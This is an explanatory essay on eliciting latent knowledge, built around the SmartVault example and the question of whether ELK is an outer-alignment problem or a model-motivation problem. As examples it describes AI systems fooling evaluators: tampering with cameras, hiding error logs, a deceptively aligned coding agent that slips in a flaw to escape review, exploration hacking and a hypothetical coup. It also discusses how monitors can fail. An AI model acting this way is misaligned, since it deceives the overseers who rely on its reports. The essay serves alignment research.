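# Is eliciting latent knowledge part of outer alignment or a separate problem about model motivation?

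## The problem of a model that knows more than its evaluators

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to answer questions according to what it knows, even when people cannot check the answers. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses to do its task but does not state in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem's name and standard example. The center looks for training methods that would stay safe however capable AI systems became. Researchers in this field often divide their work into choosing an objective that would be good for a system to pursue and making sure that the trained system pursues that objective and no other. ELK could plausibly belong to either part.

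Developers train today's AI systems largely by judging their outputs, and they can reward only what they can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not at producing correct answers.

### Losses, rewards and generalization

A present-day AI model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the outputs that the training data call for. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss. In the simplest case, the loss depends only on the outputs, not on how the model produced them.

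A reward is also a score, but it applies to behavior, for which there may be no recorded right answer. The developers let the system act or write a reply, score the result, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The trained system that chooses the actions or outputs is called the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for chatbots, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the policy learns to score well with that second model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check, such as a test that finished code must pass, can replace the human comparisons.

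Good scores in training do not determine how a model will generalize, meaning how it will behave on inputs it did not see in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was in the same place in every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

### The SmartVault

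Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with a vast number of sensors and actuators (such as locks and traps). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them.

The core of this system is the predictor. It takes what the camera has shown so far and one possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People judge how good some of these forecasts look, and the developers train a second model to reproduce their judgments. A search then goes through the possible action sequences (we can imagine it tries them all), and the vault executes the one whose forecast the second model scores highest.

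The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan. The owner only has to check that the predicted image shows a diamond on a pedestal. A few action sequences are simple enough to follow, but most are far too complicated, and a good enough predictor and search may find defenses that no human guard would have thought of.

The search ranks plans by how their forecasts look, which is also a weakness. Some action sequences end with the diamond on the pedestal, but others end with a convincing fake there, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, gives the crudest version: the thief leaves with the diamond, and a photograph of it is taped over the lens. The forecast image is the same as if the diamond were safe, so the plan gets the same score. This can happen without anything in the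 system being hostile. A doctored picture may even outrank a real defense, because the camera can show a real defense failing.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to them, but they argue that extra sensors may stop working as a safeguard once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. They also argue that an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. Even a guard who walks in and looks is a kind of sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

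So they look for the missing information in the predictor. The predictor can correctly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it only if its internal computation somewhere reflects that a photograph now covers the lens. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure to report knowledge only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and it knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, uses a broader definition. A fact can count as known even if the model cannot put it into words, provided that researchers could train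 a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it.

If the owner could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer that reflected this knowledge, the problem would be solved. The owner could reject the plan if the answer was "no", without needing to know how the tampering worked.

### Two kinds of reporter

The predictor only forecasts video, so the developers have to add a component, the reporter, to answer questions. The reporter uses the same internal state that the predictor uses to make its forecast, and turns it into answers in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault clumsily enough that people can tell exactly what happened, including any attempt to interfere with the camera. People label these episodes with correct answers, the reporter learns to match the labels, and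 the developers hope it will still answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

Whether it does depends on what the reporter has learned to compute. Christiano and colleagues describe two possibilities. A direct translator reports what the predictor's own model of the world implies, and a human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. To make the difference precise, they suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The two networks can contain different variables. The person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.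 The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly.

The human simulator computes the same variable differently. It takes only the action sequence *a* and the video *v*, including the part still to come, from the predictor and works out what a person would infer from them. It therefore computes *I*(*v*, *a*), where *I* is the person's inference. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*), where *z* is everything the predictor has inferred about the situation and *T* translates the predictor's variables into the person's. Both then read the answer off the person's variables in the same way, so their answers agree as long as the evidence in *v* and *a* is good enough for a person to get things right.

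They part where the evidence misleads. Take three plans and put the same question to each reporter: is the diamond still on the pedestal?

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and a photograph covers the lens | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

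People can label the first two rows correctly, and the reporters earn the same training score on rows like these. The row the owner cares about is the third, which nobody watching the video can label correctly. If the reporter is a human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help. The plan with the photograph still passes the owner's inspection, and the search still favors plans that fool the camera well enough.

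The human simulator has access to the predictor's state and contains a good model of how people reason, but it lacks a connection from that state to the answer. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement that accompanied the longer document, accordingly describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this is a caricature, since no large model will be a tidy network of labeled variables. They use the simple case because a training method that is unreliable there gives little reason for confidence in a messier one. They chose a predictor of camera images because it is the cleanest setting, but the same problem arises for any system that has picked up knowledge in training and uses it to score well. Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example with a chatbot.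 Asked what happens when you break a mirror, the model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked whether that is true, it answers that it is a superstition. The model had the information both times, but it had learned to continue text the way text usually continues, and the first question is usually followed by the first answer.

### Faults in the score and faults in the model

The dispute about ELK often uses alignment researchers' terms for the ways training can go wrong. One of these is reward misspecification, which means that the training signal scores some bad behavior at least as highly as good behavior. Wang and colleagues define it using two functions. Let *r*\*(*x*, *y*) be the true value, to the developers, of output *y* in situation *x*, and let *r̃*(*x*, *y*) be the score that training uses. The reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* fails to preserve the order in which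 *r*\* ranks the outputs. They also point out that a crude score groups different behaviors together, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same mark. The vault's original score is misspecified in this way because it depends on how the video looks, and so gives a guarded diamond and a photograph of a diamond the same mark.

Outer alignment is, roughly, the task of finding a training objective that would be good to pursue. Inner alignment is, roughly, the task of ensuring that the trained model pursues the intended objective and not another that scored equally well in training. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where outer alignment concerns the gap between the objective the programmers specify and the goal they have in mind, and inner alignment concerns the gap between the specified objective and the one the model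 has learned. Many writers treat outer alignment as nearly the same thing as avoiding reward misspecification, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025), for instance, discusses outer alignment under that heading. The exact definitions differ in ways that matter for where ELK belongs.

The agent that missed the coin shows how an inner failure can occur without an outer one. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, its reward was correct: the agent got it if and only if it collected the coin. What the agent learned was to go to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. A developer who checked the reward for errors would have found none. (Nothing prevents both kinds of failure from occurring together, and in practice it may be hard to say how much each contributed.)

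Deceptive alignment is a more alarming kind of inner failure, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different aim it will pursue later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* imagines a system that writes software and earns a reward for each change that human reviewers approve. It learns the goal of getting changes approved rather than writing good code, and it takes shortcuts when the reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it, give it more permissions and watch it less. It then slips in a change with a hidden flaw that lets it install further code without review. A human simulator need not be deceptively aligned. It may have no long-term aim, and it would answer the same way whether or not anyone was about to grant it more permissions.

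These terms also depend on a distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. Consider a used-car dealer on commission. He knows that the customer wants a car that will last, and he may be able to describe what she wants better than she can. He uses this knowledge to decide which faults to mention and which to leave for her to discover. Learning more about her needs would make him a better salesman without making him care whether the car lasts. When people say that an AI model "cares" about something, they mean that its choices tend to bring that thing about, not merely that they take it into account. They need not mean that the model has feelings. The system in the vault could represent the fact that the diamond is gone, and even the fact that the owner wants to hear about it, and still answer "yes", because the computation that selects the answer uses neither fact.

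There are two possible explanations for the false "yes" the owner hears when asking about the diamond. The owner may have been rewarding the wrong thing, answers that look right to a person, in which case the cure is a score that tracks the truth. Christiano and colleagues wanted an honest reporter partly as an ingredient of such a score. Or the score may have been correct on every question anyone asked, and training still produced a reporter that does not report what the predictor represents. On this second explanation, the problem is in the model, and a better reward would not fix it.

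The answer could matter because researchers organize their work around such classifications. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces misalignment to two sources, flawed specifications and goals that generalize badly, and assigns different work to each. For flawed specifications it proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. In one version, two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's work, so a lawyer reviewing a contract of several thousand pages need only examine the few lines in dispute. If a false "yes" from the vault is a fault in the reward, better judges are the natural thing to invest in. If the fault lies in the model's motivation, a laboratory could improve its judges for years and still have a human simulator answering the owner's questions. The effort would then do more good in finding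 out which reporter results from training and how to change that.

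## The case that it belongs to outer alignment

People who place ELK in outer alignment reason from cases like the SmartVault, which chooses its plans by a plain search. Nobody trained the search, so it cannot have learned the wrong goal, but it still picks the plan with the photograph if that plan scores best. They argue that if faithfully maximizing a score produces a disaster, the fault lies in the score. Here, the score left out the predictor's knowledge that the diamond was gone.

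### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, first author on the document that named ELK, reached a similar view by another route earlier in 2021. He wrote that he was looking for a good objective to train AI systems on, not for ways to ensure they robustly pursue it, and that this was roughly outer alignment. Because "find a good objective" is vague, he proposed a special case that isolates the problem. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The system's average behavior is all that matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, no AI system can seize resources or corrupt its own training before retraining changes its behavior.

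In a low-stakes setting, bad generalization does little harm before developers can correct it, so they don't have to foresee it. The developers of the agent that missed the coin would let it fail for a while, add the levels where the coin had moved to the training data, and score each miss as a failure until the agent learned to collect the coin.

Christiano stated the goal as a bound on regret, the total utility that the system loses over *T* decisions compared with an aligned system. ρ is the most that any single decision can gain or lose if every later decision is aligned. The latency *k* is the number of decisions between collecting data and acting on a model trained on them. The goal is to keep regret within O(ρ*k*√*T*), that is, at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T* when *T* is large. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely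 at the UK AI Security Institute, restates the bound and adds the condition that the training objective must be perfect.

The bound is useful because it grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. If ρ is 1, *k* is 10 and the constant is 1, the regret over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, a tenth of what the system would lose by getting every decision as wrong as possible. Over a million decisions, the regret is at most 10,000, or a hundredth of the maximum loss.

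The bound follows from splitting total regret into losses on single decisions. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected utility if the system outputs *y* at decision *t* and all its later decisions are aligned. Let *y*ₜ be its actual output and *y*\*ₜ an aligned model's output. Then *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) = *U*ₜ₊₁(*y*\*ₜ₊₁), because both sides describe the same history, with the system's own decisions up to *t* and aligned ones after that. When the differences *U*ₜ(*y*\*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) are summed over all *t*, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total regret, which is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the system obtained. Gradient descent reduces this kind of single-decision loss. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also global), then by a standard theorem their sum grows no faster than √*T*.

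Neural network losses are not convex, so this argument is not a proof for real systems. Christiano thought the gap was tolerable because poor optimization would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and because anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find.

The argument takes *U*ₜ for granted. Retraining lets a policy adapt to new situations, but somebody has to score what the policy did there in each round. If a system guards ten thousand vaults, each holding a cheap diamond, and retrains every night, no single theft matters. But if the cameras show a diamond in every vault even after thefts, each night's training rewards the system for what the cameras show. The thefts then continue at the same rate or a higher one, because training corrects only the errors that someone records. Christiano concluded that a good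 objective probably requires something like "knowing what the model knows". He also argued that low stakes do not make this harmless, because even in a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps, things can go badly if people understand none of the steps.

The claim that a low-stakes setting leaves only outer alignment to solve is a little too strong. Buhl and her coauthors tried to build a full safety argument on such a setting and found that a good objective was not enough. Their example is an AI research agent that works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, then sends back a paper before the developers reset everything. The objective comes from debate, a form of the amplified oversight described earlier, in which a human judge, or a model of one, decides which of two AI systems is right. A model might still avoid certain high-scoring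 strategies so that training never reinforces them, which the field calls exploration hacking. Buhl and her coauthors therefore require evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward, and they do not yet know how to get it. They consider this gap easier to work on than scheming in general, because a mostly trustworthy reward gives them something definite to measure against. They also list a worry that bears directly on ELK, which is that a debate may need an enormous tree of arguments to bring out knowledge that a model picked up as a rule of thumb.

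### Four plans and three scores

An example with invented numbers shows what an honest reporter adds to the vault's score. People rate the predicted video from 0 to 100, and the reporter answers the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The score with the reporter is the people's rating if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

| Plan | Video alone | With an honest answer | With a human simulator's answer |
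|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock, and smoke hides the pedestal for a minute | 80 | Yes: 80 | Yes: 80 |
| A trap catches the thief beside the pedestal | 92 | Yes: **92** | Yes: 92 |
| The thief takes the diamond and a photograph covers the lens | **99** | No: 0 | Yes: **99** |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | 5 | No: 0 | No: 0 |

Judged on the video alone, the photograph wins because it shows a calm room, while the trap shows a struggle. Honest answers rule out the photograph, so the trap wins. With the human simulator, the photograph wins again, because the simulator changes only the score of the open theft, which would have lost anyway.

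The honest reporter doesn't need to be certain. Suppose it gives a probability that the diamond is there, and each plan's score is that probability times the plan's rating. If the reporter gives the trap 95%, the trap scores 87.4, and the photograph loses as long as the reporter gives it less than about 88%. Mild suspicion is therefore enough among these four plans. But a search over billions of plans may find one on which the reporter is wrong, and experiments have begun to test how reliable elicited knowledge remains under this kind of search.

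### What partial views reward

The table relies on invented ratings, including the 99 that makes the photograph win, but a theorem makes the same point without them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reward learning from human comparisons when the policy sees the full state of its environment but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file.

The evaluator uses observations from two runs to form a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return, or total reward, under that belief. The larger the difference in expected return, the more likely this preference is. The usual learning method treats these choices as based on what actually happened, so it learns *G*ₒ, how good a run looks to the evaluator, instead of *G*, how good it is. A fully optimized policy then maximizes *J*ₒ, the average of *G*ₒ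 over its runs, instead of *J*, the average of *G*.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J*ₒ. It gains in appearance by making people think too well of it.
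- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower *J*. It gives up real value in order to look as good as it is, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next week.

The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. This is because, for any policy, *J*ₒ − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Going from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises *J*ₒ and lowers *J*, so the difference between the two errors has to grow, which means people overestimate more, underestimate less or both.

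In two examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the assistant can discard the error messages from a failed installation. If the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely when no message appears, training favors hiding the errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious person takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. Training then favors a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. In small simulations, the assistant switched from one behavior to another at the mathematically predicted level of suspicion, with four exceptions in the second case.

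An obvious remedy is to model what the evaluator can see and interpret the feedback accordingly. The same paper shows that even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, some return functions can remain impossible to tell apart, because they have the same expected value under every belief the evaluator might form (up to a constant, which affects no choice). For instance, when the software installs correctly, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors, so the feedback fixes only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward that strongly favors discarding errors fits all the data, and training on it would teach the assistant to hide failures. In a test on four versions of the examples, modeling the evaluator's beliefs led to the truly best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those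 successes to luck.

This is good evidence for the outer-alignment view. Sometimes the feedback doesn't contain the missing information at all, so interpreting the feedback better can't recover it. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the policy to get it, which they compare to ELK. But the theorem concerns policies that maximize the learned reward. It shows that a flawed reward is enough to cause trouble, but not whether a good reward would be enough to ensure safety. Questioning the policy also has its own difficulty, since it replaces the task of modeling a person's beliefs with the task of translating a machine's.

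*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the result by dropping the unrealistic assumption that people assign probabilities to entire histories of the environment. Its evaluator judges features, such as whether a robot hand grasped the ball. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Adapting large pretrained models to stand in for the evaluator's beliefs, as the paper suggests, is still only a proposal.

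*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what the agent did and earns reward for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent is penalized for those the verifier upholds. In tests on small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative, and it kept much of its advantage when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent.

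The game's guarantee of honesty does not cover ELK's hard cases. A perfect verifier gives the monitor *c* points for a correct accusation and −*c* for an unfounded one. Li and colleagues prove that the agent and monitor are both faithful at equilibrium if the penalty outweighs the gains from deception and the real verifier's expected score always differs from the perfect verifier's by less than *c*/2. Suppose the monitor correctly reports the photograph over the lens, but the verifier cannot follow the vault's actions and rejects the report as unfounded. The verifier then gives −*c* instead of *c*, an error of 2*c*, so the guarantee does not hold in the situation for which Christiano and his coauthors wanted a reporter.

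### A reward for more than diamonds

The owner of the vault cares only about whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and can ask about that directly. But a reward for a powerful general-purpose AI would have to cover everything people care about. Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to sketch how honest answers could lead to such a reward.

Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI turned out to be having it bake delicious cakes. An AI called Cakey bakes cakes over and over, and people score each one from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to score its cakes as 10s for the rest of time. That is a very good way to get a high score, so a better-behaved optimizer of the same score would be no help. The plan is to obtain Cakey's knowledge without its goal:

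1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The search looks for useful knowledge and never trains an agent to maximize cake scores.
2. Solve ELK for the model of the world those instructions contain. The most useful instruction may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", and somebody has to connect the simulation's contents to ideas like people being alive.
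3. Have the assisted person use that model and those connections to score predicted futures, by a rule such as: keep people safe, keep options open, and let future people decide what to aim for.
4. Train a model to reproduce the scores, and use it as the reward for a new system, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

Christiano and colleagues think the procedure in the cake example could replace any reward that depends on consequences, whether developers train a policy on it or run a search like the vault's. After looking at many of the obvious hard cases, they believed that much of the difficulty of the whole plan lay in solving ELK. The most direct ground for calling ELK an outer-alignment problem is that they expected a solution, combined with the other steps, to yield reward signals they would be happy for AI systems to maximize.

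### Narrow questions and a chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough for the plan's scoring rule, even though the rule seems to need an AI that can say what is good for humanity. Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. The AI need not explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

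The main question is why a predicted future looks fine. The simple explanation is that the people in it are fine and the cameras work. But the cameras might be pointing at a film, at lifelike machines, or at the right people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these could look normal only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. An honest reporter should at least be able to deny the simple explanation, though it may say only that "something beyond your ken" happened.

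Asking about causes also helps with vague concepts. If we ask an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, it may be unclear whether some exotic arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether the object came from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

Such modest questions might be enough because, if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. And if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so a cautious scorer can give that future a lower score without resolving the uncertainty.

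An appendix to the ELK document turns this into a utility function using indirect normativity, which defines a good outcome by what some trusted process would conclude about it. Here the process is a chain of delegation. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a possible world with a possible version of you in it. You use honest answers to compare those versions over the next 24 hours or so and pick one, *H*₁. For example, you might pick a version who ate over one who missed a meal. The AI then predicts whom *H*₁ would choose, whom that person would choose, and so on for a long time. It takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

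At each link in the chain of delegates, a person makes only a local judgment, like those people already make when they decide what sort of person to become. Later delegates have had time to learn about things the first person cannot yet evaluate. The AI doesn't need to know the delegates' opinions in detail. It can keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions. Delegates judge worlds other than their own, so that an AI cannot raise a world's rating by making its inhabitants easy to please.

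The scheme depends on some large assumptions. Keeping people safe must be fairly easy even while the AI competes for influence, people must accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to make up their minds, and the AI and the delegates must both reason at least as well as the argument in the appendix was reasoned. Errors could also accumulate along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face that risk, since everyone's future depends on a succession of slightly different selves.

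Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, gave a blunter version in 2022, in which developers elicit what the model knows about what people really want, turn that knowledge into a utility function, and give the function to a reinforcement-learning agent. He starts with a predictor because developers can train one by comparing its forecasts with what happened, whereas nobody knows a good way to write down human values and fit them to data. A sufficiently good predictor of human behavior should already contain a model of those values, so developers shouldn't need to learn them separately.

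Marks called his own story "kinda insane". Human values are far more complicated than the location of a diamond, and much less clearly bounded. He doubted that anyone could elicit them completely and said he had offered the three steps as an aspiration. The premise may also be false, because people may act on short-term habits rather than stable values, or their behavior may not reveal their values. He thought narrow elicitation could plausibly keep people safe for a while, and found the delegation scheme "pretty crazy but not obviously impossible". When a commenter replied that a policy trained on a good reward may still pursue something else, he agreed and said he had meant only outer alignment.

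### What the plan leaves undone

Most of the plan is still a sketch. Christiano and colleagues call their picture rough, expect it to change, and see many potential problems in every step. Nobody has shown how to search for instructions that would match a powerful AI's skill. The central step also has no known worst-case solution, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%.

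Even with an honest reporter, the chain of delegation would have unsolved problems. Because the world is uncertain, each person would choose among probability distributions over delegates, and it is not settled how to combine the preferences of everyone who might come next. The AI would also have to answer elaborate conditional questions, such as what you would say next week if it took one action today and another tomorrow. An AI that plans far ahead must consider such cases in some form, but that form may not let people ask about them.

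Subtle manipulation is harder still. You might watch a ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman skill by someone who wants the world full of paperclips, and five years later sincerely decide to devote your life to making them. Nothing would have happened that you would recognize as wrong, and narrow elicitation cannot distinguish a clever plan you don't understand from ordinary chance. The chain would pass through the converted version of you, who would approve of the paperclips.

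The proposed answer is to look across the many futures that seemed equally good to you beforehand. If you want paperclips in only one of them, the AI should distrust that one. This requires working out how things could have gone if other people, including adversaries, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that defining such counterfactuals would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK. Averaging can also mislead. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, a simple average would favor the outcomes in which they go mad. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are used to.

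Even a perfect version of the plan would not remove the danger, as they acknowledge. Its last step trains a new system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey, on the new reward, and training may produce a deceptively aligned policy. In that case, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey would still endanger people even though its reward was flawless.

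## The case that it is a separate problem about the model

If Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey can be dangerous under a flawless reward, the danger must come from the trained system, and some people conclude that ELK is a problem with the trained system too. They might rely on either of two claims. The generalization claim is that training a reporter on questions people can check does not determine how it will answer questions they can't check. The motivation claim is that a model can know the truth and still answer falsely because a false answer helps it pursue a goal. Either would explain the false "yes" about the diamond, which may be why people treat them as one claim. But they have different premises, and someone could accept the generalization claim and reject the motivation claim.

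### Equal scores in training

The generalization claim has three premises:

1. Developers can grade a reporter only on questions whose answers people can check.
2. On those questions, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers.
3. If the loss depends only on the answers, two reporters that give the same answers have the same loss, so the loss gives gradient descent no reason to end at one rather than the other.

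It follows that grading answers, however carefully, doesn't settle which reporter the developers get.

Suppose the developers have 1,000 questions about the vault that they can check and 100 that they can't. In 60 of those 100 cases the diamond is where it appears to be. In the other 40 it has gone and the camera still shows it. If the predictor understands all these cases, the direct translator answers all 100 correctly and the human simulator answers 60 correctly. None of this shows up in training, where an "error" is a disagreement with the label:

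| Labels used in training | Direct translator's errors | Human simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 checkable questions, all labeled correctly | 0 | 0 |
| The same 1,000, but the camera misled people about 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The 1,000 correct labels, plus people's guesses about the other 100 | 40 | 0 |

With five bad labels, training penalizes the direct translator for answering those questions correctly. Finding and correcting the labels is useful, but it only restores the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Adding ten thousand more checkable questions would not break the tie. Christiano and colleagues remark that the human simulator is in some sense the correct model of the data, since the labels came from people watching videos.

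Astral Codex Ten uses a coin flip as an analogy for what happens next, which is a little misleading because gradient descent systematically tends to find some functions rather than others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. Nobody knows which way it would go for a very capable predictor. It might favor honesty, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would simply translate an understanding the predictor has already built up. The claim is only that the scores don't guarantee an honest reporter.

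### Better labels

An obvious response is to make more of the 100 questions checkable. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of doing so.

A trusted person could run the vault by hand, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one that a watcher doesn't think to check. The watcher checks a few others, finds no sign of them, and decides that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, also gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

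So people might use AI assistants to learn such facts. But even if the assistants are honest, gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The aim is a safe method that needs only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, so the vault's AI may know things that people cannot learn within that budget. The new bad reporter simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce.

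The most speculative method is imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. If it worked, people would have a model as good as the predictor's, but it might contain nothing that obviously corresponds to a diamond. Similarly, someone could have the source code of the universe and run it without knowing which parts represent furniture. People would still need to be told where the diamond is, which is the problem they started with.

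Each method shrinks the set of uncheckable questions, but each leaves a better-informed simulator that does as well as the direct translator on every question that can be checked. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest it ran in early 2022, describes the same problem in a group of entries. These entries proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter could instead extrapolate to an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the series, and a good enough plan would still fool that evaluator.

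### Adding a penalty

If two reporters give the same answers, developers can still try to separate them by how they compute those answers. This is the purpose of a regularizer, a term added to the loss that favors some models over others with the same answers. Training then minimizes

*L*(θ) + λΩ(θ),

where θ stands for the reporter's parameters, *L* is the loss on the questions, Ω is the penalty and λ is a positive number that sets its weight. (Whether Ω counts as part of the objective or part of the training method depends on one's definitions.) Let the subscripts *T* and *S* stand for the direct translator and the human simulator. The translator has the lower total when

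*L*ₜ − *L*ₛ < λ(Ωₛ − Ωₜ).

With perfect labels the left side is zero, so the translator wins whenever its penalty is lower, whatever the value of λ. If *L* is the share of errors and five of 1,000 labels are bad, the left side is 0.005. If Ωₜ is 3, Ωₛ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the right side is 0.02, so the translator wins. With these values, it wins as long as fewer than 20 of the 1,000 labels are bad in this way. If Ωₜ is 8 instead, the translator loses even with perfect labels.

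With a larger λ, the method can tolerate more bad labels, but only up to a point. A reporter that says "yes" to everything might have a penalty of zero and get 30% of the questions wrong, in which case it would score better than both of the others once λ exceeds 0.1. Christiano and colleagues regard bad labels as the more manageable part of the problem. Developers could, for instance, mark an answer wrong only if a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. The harder part is finding an Ω that is reliably lower for the direct translator. They tested each candidate by trying to describe a predictor that would make it fail. The predictor had to be possible but not necessarily likely, because they wanted a method that works whatever the predictor turns out to be.

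"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers penalizing complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the size of that dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as a collection of atoms or fields, even "how many people are here?" may need a very long entry, while the human simulator stays the same size.

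They work this out in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people see only how many cells are alive in each block of a million, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern's. The human simulator stores only people's rules for how the objects behave, and those rules grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

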